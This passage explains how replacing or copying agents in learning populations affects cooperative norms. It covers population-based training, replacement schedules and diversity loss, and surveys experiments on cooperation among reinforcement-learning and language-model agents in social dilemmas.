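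These are predictions, because no published experiment seems to have reset neural networks in games with partly conflicting interests. Some evolutionary models study a similar situation. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) studies players who can leave a partner and start again with another. A defector can then exploit one partner after the next, so cooperation survives only if new partners first go through a period of low payoffs. Resets could give a similar opportunity to an incumbent that never moves, because they keep supplying partners who don't remember being cheated.

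An operator would also have to decide what happens to the agents' reputations. *Upstream reciprocity versus downstream reciprocity* (2026) compares two rules for populations with overlapping generations. One clears everybody's reputation whenever newcomers arrive, and the other gives only the newcomers a clean record. Under the first rule, an incumbent that had exploited one group of newcomers would meet the next with a clean record.

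## What changes when poor performers are replaced by copies of successful agents?

If an operator overwrites a poor performer with a copy of a successful agent instead of resetting its weights, the newcomer follows the same norms as the agent it was copied from. A norm can then survive turnover without any newcomer learning it, but only if its followers score well enough for the operator to copy them. Under selective replacement, the newcomer prior therefore changes depending on which agents are doing well.

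### Population-based training

*Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced a popular method of this kind, mainly to tune hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that control how a network learns.

Each agent starts with random weights and its own hyperparameters and trains for a while. The program then scores it, for instance by its average reward over its last ten episodes. If the agent ranks in the bottom 20 per cent, the program replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of an agent picked at random from the top 20 per cent. The program then multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, and training continues from the copied weights until the next evaluation.

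In the reinforcement-learning experiments, populations had between 10 and 80 agents, and each agent trained for 1 to 10 million steps between evaluations. On 15 tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, the best of 40 agents averaged 106 per cent of human performance with copying and 93 per cent without it.

The perturbation changes only how a copy learns, so the copy starts with the same norm as its parent. The two can diverge only with further training.

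### How the schedule sets the strength of selection

Under selective replacement, the replacement fraction and interval affect which agents leave and which ones multiply, as well as how many leave.

Suppose 49 of 50 agents follow a cooperative norm, and the one free-rider and any copies of it outscore them all. If the operator replaces the worst agent with a copy of the best after each evaluation, every newcomer is a free-rider, and the norm disappears after 49 evaluations. Now suppose the operator instead replaces the bottom ten agents with copies of random members of the top ten. At first the free-rider produces one copy per evaluation on average, because the other nine possible parents are cooperators. The number of free-riders grows to about 2, 4, 8 and then 16, at which point all the possible parents are free-riders, and so are all ten newcomers in each later evaluation. The norm disappears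 after about eight evaluations, but this takes 80 replacements instead of 49. Replacing a larger fraction of agents at each evaluation therefore speeds up selection, even though each replacement is less selective.

The interval determines how much of the effect of an agent's behaviour shows up in its score. In the earlier group of four, each member gains 1 per period if everyone works. A member who shirks gets 1.5 once and nothing afterwards, because the others stop working too. If the population contains many such groups and the operator scores agents after one period, the shirker's 1.5 puts it above every worker, and its behaviour spreads. If the operator waits two periods, the shirker still has 1.5, but members of groups where everyone kept working have 2, so the operator copies them instead. The threat of punishment can therefore protect a norm from selection only if the interval is long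 enough for the punishment to lower the offender's score. Even then, the operator would remove the shirker's three colleagues first, because they have only 0.5 each.

In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025) varied the interval between replacements. They studied simulated robots that each learned to move alone, so no norms were involved. In populations of 32, they replaced the bottom quarter with copies from the top quarter every 1, 10, 25 or 50 million steps. With the shortest interval, the best robot after 50 million steps did about as well as or better than one from a population without copying on four of five tasks. After a billion steps, it did worse on four of the five. On a two-legged walking task, it scored 3,870, compared with 7,005 without copying. Most of the longer intervals did better than no copying, but the best interval depended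 on the task.

Early scores can mislead because some solutions that score well quickly can't be improved much further. A humanoid robot can earn a high reward by running on one leg, and frequent copying may fill the population with that gait before other robots have developed a better one. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes population based training as greedy, because choices that bring quick gains can lower performance later. A cooperative norm whose benefits take time to appear would be at a similar disadvantage.

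### When free-riders score highest

A longer interval between evaluations does not help if free-riders outscore cooperators however long the period. In the public goods game described earlier, if groups form at random and nobody punishes free-riding, free-riders earn 6 tokens more on average than full contributors, whatever the share of each in the population. They therefore rank higher at every evaluation, and copying continues until everyone free-rides.

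Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) found this problem in reinforcement learners in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*. They used population-based training on 50 agents in two games, drawing five players at random for each episode. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the orchard to remove waste from the water, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples, so picking them too quickly destroys the supply. When selection depended on each agent's own return, the group's total reward fell to 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, which is what players get if they all pick as fast as they can.

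The researchers then gave each agent a small extra network that turned the recent rewards of all five players into an internal reward. An agent could now receive internal reward for other players' success, and selection acted on this network too. Cleanup scores did not improve, and Harvest scores improved only moderately. An agent that receives internal reward when others eat may spend its time cleaning while they collect apples. Its own return is then lower than theirs, so the program tends to replace it with a copy of a more selfish agent.

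Matching cooperative agents with each other, so that a cleaner shared the benefits with other cleaners, restored cooperation. This worked well for agents that had the extra reward network but had no effect without it. Cooperation also returned when all five players in an episode shared the same reward network. These shared networks were selected by the group's total return, while the rest of each agent was still selected by its own return. This worked even with random matching, and did as well as a hand-designed aversion to inequality. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared network may represent a cultural norm, which can spread independently of the success of individual agents.

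Copying the highest earners was not enough to produce cooperation. The results don't show that copying caused the failures, because every version of the experiment used it and self-interested reinforcement learners usually fail in such games even without copying. The researchers did not vary the replacement schedule.

### How copying uses up variety

Copying makes a population more uniform even if the performance scores are meaningless. Suppose a share *x* of a population of *N* agents follows norm A and the rest follow norm B. An operator then replaces a random agent with a copy of a random agent. One measure of diversity is the probability that two randomly drawn agents follow different norms, which is 2*x*(1 − *x*).

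In one replacement, the share following A rises by 1/*N* with probability *x*(1 − *x*) and falls by 1/*N* with the same probability, so on average it stays the same. But when the share does change, diversity, *x*(1 − *x*), falls by an average of 1/*N*². The expected loss is therefore 2*x*(1 − *x*)/*N*², so each replacement multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 2/*N*². If the operator replaces everyone at once, and each newcomer copies a random member of the old population, this multiplies expected diversity by 1 − 1/*N*.

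Alexandre, Abbara and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Wright-Fisher and Moran models*, connect these two cases, which are standard models in population genetics. In a large population, replacing a share *ρ* at each event removes about *ρ*(2 − *ρ*)/*N* of the diversity. These are the exact figures for a population of 20:

| Agents replaced per event | Events per full turnover | Diversity left after one turnover | After ten turnovers |
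|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 90.5% | 37% |
| 5 | 4 | 91.3% | 40% |
| 10 | 2 | 92.5% | 46% |
| 20 | 1 | 95.0% | 60% |

Replacing agents one at a time removes 9.5 per cent of the diversity over one full turnover, almost twice as much as replacing them all at once. When agents leave one at a time, both how long each one stays and how often others copy it depend on chance, and an agent that stays longer leaves more copies, whereas agents that all leave together have stayed equally long.

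Replacing agents in large batches damaged the norm most in the model where newcomers learn by contact, but when newcomers are copies of successful agents, replacing everyone at once leaves about as many followers of the norm as before. The loss falls on whichever norm becomes rare by chance.

Under neutral copying, where an agent's norm does not affect its chance of being copied or replaced, the probability that a norm spreads to the whole population equals its initial share. A norm that 15 of 20 agents follow has a 75 per cent chance of becoming universal and a 25 per cent chance of disappearing. Once everyone follows the same norm, further copying cannot change it, even if another would serve the population better. Unlike agents that start learning from scratch, copies inherit the habits of existing agents. If the parent network has lost its ability to learn, the copy has lost it too.

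Selection removes variety faster than chance does. In each of two experiments where Jaderberg and colleagues traced their agents' ancestry, the whole final population descended from a single initial agent. Populations of ten or fewer gave more variable and sometimes poorer results, while those of 20 or more improved consistently.

In a separate test, Doulazmi and colleagues gave every agent the same fixed hyperparameters and copied only weights. Frequent copying could still leave a population worse off than no copying. To address this, they divided the 32 agents into four subpopulations with different replacement intervals and let below-average agents in one take the weights of better agents in another. After a billion steps, this method outperformed both frequent copying and no copying on all five tasks. A slowly changing subpopulation might preserve alternative norms in the same way.

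Batch size also affects how likely a better norm is to spread from a single agent. Alexandre and colleagues calculated this probability for a variant whose carriers leave slightly more copies than others. In a large population, a variant with a 2 per cent advantage has about a 2 per cent chance of taking over when agents are replaced one at a time, and about a 4 per cent chance when all are replaced at once. Most improvements therefore disappear by chance before selection can spread them. The same figures apply to free-riding if it gives an agent a 2 per cent advantage, so larger batches help any behaviour that raises an agent's score to spread.

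### Generosity among language-model agents

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) was an early test of whether language-model agents can develop a cooperative norm under selective replacement. Twelve agents each started with ten units of a resource. In every round they were paired at random, and one member of each pair could give any part of its resources to the other, who received double the amount. No two agents met twice, so a donor could benefit only if later partners rewarded its generosity. Donors could see what the recipient had given in its last turn as donor, what that earlier partner had given before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

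After 12 rounds, the six richest agents survived into the next generation and six new agents replaced the rest, so the replacement fraction was one half. The new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores before writing their own strategies. Each run lasted ten generations, with five runs for each of three models.

Agents that received a donation in the last round ended up richer than those that gave one, whatever their strategies. To remove this luck from the selection, the researchers ran every game twice, so that each agent was once a donor and once a recipient in the final round, and averaged the two scores.

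Cooperation rose across generations in three of the five runs with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but not with Gemini 1.5 Flash or GPT-4o. In the first generation, agents donated an average of 50, 53 and 54 per cent of their resources in the three successful Claude runs, and 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that there is a threshold of initial cooperation below which a population ends in mutual defection. Five runs are too few to establish this. Even if initial donations made no difference, the two unsuccessful runs would have had the lowest ones one time in ten.

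Selection for wealth can favour generous agents only if other agents give less to stingy ones. In the most successful Claude run, selection favoured more generous agents in six generations, compared with two in the best GPT-4o run. This suggests that the Claude population rewarded generosity, although the effect seems to have been weak.

Newcomers may account for some of the trend. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had just read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. If the program had picked survivors at random and newcomers had always given 4 percentage points more than the survivors' average, the population's average would still have risen by 2 points at each replacement, or 18 points over the nine replacements in a run. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they can't rule out such a bias.

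They also never varied the share of agents that survived. Their additional tests changed how much a donation was worth to the recipient and how far back donors could see. Keeping only the top three agents would make selection stricter but leave newcomers with fewer strategies to learn from. The experiment can't show which effect would matter more.

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) raises two other objections. The experimenters' program supplied the information about past donations, whereas real agents might have to rely on one another for it. Cooperation is also not an equilibrium in a game with a fixed number of rounds. The second objection has less force here because the agents did not know the number of rounds and so could not reason backward from the last one.

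### Random replacement as a control

Researchers can separate the effect of selection from the newcomers' own tendencies by replacing the same number of agents at random. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) included this neutral condition in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. Each population had 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem.

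Two of the conditions were markets in which agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer. In one, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid one unit for each token, or fragment of text, they produced. When an agent went bankrupt, the program picked one of the five most profitable agents at random, and a language model rewrote that agent's prompt for the replacement. In the neutral condition, the program removed two random agents per round and based their replacements' prompts on those of other random agents. Each condition had ten runs.

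| Condition | Agents replaced per round | Accuracy in first round | Accuracy in last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 0.74 | 37% | 94% | 5.1 |
| Charges for tokens | 1.99 | 37% | 10% | 1.3 |
| Neutral | 2 | 38% | 67% | 6.7 |

Accuracy seems to have risen even in the neutral condition, which had no selection, probably because the model that rewrote the prompts tended to make them more elaborate. With only ten runs, though, this rise could be due to chance. Fines raised accuracy by 57 points from the first round, but by only 27 points relative to the neutral condition. Token charges lowered it by 27 points from the first round and by 57 points relative to the neutral condition. Without the neutral condition, a researcher would probably have overestimated the effect of fines and underestimated the effect of token charges.

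The control replaces about as many agents as the token market but nearly three times as many as the market with fines. If the bias grows in proportion to the number of rewritten prompts, a control with 0.74 replacements per round would have ended at about 49 per cent, and selection would explain 45 points of the 57-point rise. A neutral control therefore needs the same replacement rate as the condition it is compared with.

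The replacement rate in the two markets depended on how many agents went bankrupt. An agent broke even at 80 per cent accuracy in the first market and at 100 tokens per answer in the second. By the last round, the average agent in the first market was comfortably profitable, but the average agent in the second still used 160 tokens per answer and lost 60 units per round, which helps explain why turnover was higher there.

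The number of surviving lineages shows how much variety selection removes at a given replacement rate. The token market and the neutral condition replaced almost the same number of agents, but in eight of ten token-market runs the whole final population descended from one founder. This never happened in the neutral condition.

Accuracy in this experiment is a task trait, not a norm. The agents worked alone, had no memory and never saw one another's answers, so they had no expectations of one another. They also did not know the payment rules, so they could not have adapted to them deliberately. Still, the token market shows how selection for one trait can remove another. It charged only for tokens, but agents that wrote less also made more mistakes. A norm that takes time or text to follow, such as checking with others before using a shared resource, could disappear in the same way under pressure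 to save tokens.

The same control would work in the donor game. The program would choose six survivors at random and let the newcomers read their strategies as before. If donations among Claude agents still rose, the newcomers' own generosity would be enough to explain the trend.

### Later tests of cooperation

Some later studies avoid the problem of biased newcomers by letting them inherit a type exactly. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) developed a method in which language models write complete strategies for a repeated two-player prisoner's dilemma. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied it to four newer models in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*. Each population had 12 agents, whose strategies were aggressive, cooperative or neutral. The simulation replaced one agent at a time, with higher-payoff types more likely to be copied, until only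 one type remained. It ran 500 times for each condition.

Under neutral copying, each type takes over with a probability equal to its initial share, so these tests need no separate neutral condition. When all three types began with four agents each, the baseline was 33 per cent. Cooperation was the most common outcome for ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and in those ten it took over in 39 to 70 per cent of runs. Aggression took over in no more than 27 per cent of runs for any combination.

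Mistakes weakened this advantage. When eight of the 12 agents began as aggressive, the baseline for aggression taking over was 67 per cent, but with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the standard prompt it took over in only 12 per cent of runs. That rose to 60 per cent when each move had a 10 per cent chance of being flipped. With one prompt for Gemini 2.5 Flash it reached 77 per cent, above the baseline, so selection there seems to have favoured aggression.

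The effect of copying successful agents also depends on how long agents expect to interact. In tournaments described in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025), strategies multiplied according to their scores. Conditional cooperators could thrive when a match had a 10 per cent chance of ending after each round, but cooperation collapsed when that chance was 75 per cent. The tournament design amplified selection to speed up the results.

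Findings also differ between settings. In the survival simulations of *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), where language-model agents judge one another's conduct, selfish agents did badly in every setting. By contrast, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, found that selfishness usually spread when agents were anonymous and played in large groups. They simulated 512 users who each chose a model and told it to act either selfishly or for the collective good. After every four games, each user compared results with a random other user and might copy that user's choice. The table shows the state of the population after about 2,000 generations, with welfare on a scale from the worst possible outcome to the best:

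| Game | Collective agents, groups of 4 | Collective agents, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to competition between groups. If half of the users choose collective agents, about one in 16 random groups of four will consist entirely of collective agents, and the members of such a group may earn enough for others to copy them. Random groups of 64 almost never consist entirely of collective agents. Contributors in the study's public goods game also get back less in larger groups, receiving half of what they give in a group of four but only 3 per cent in a group of 64.

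The researchers also varied the strength of selection, which is how much the difference in payoffs affects whether one user copies another. For any two users, the probability that the first would copy the second and the probability that the second would copy the first add up to one, so on average half of the users copy someone in each generation, whatever the strength of selection. The researchers could therefore change selection without changing the rate of copying, which is rarely possible with selective replacement. The results depended on the strength of selection, but larger groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes.

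Changing the number of games between rounds of copying, in effect the replacement interval, made little difference. But each strategy was a fixed program, so a longer interval only reduced the role of luck in the scores and gave the agents no extra time to learn.
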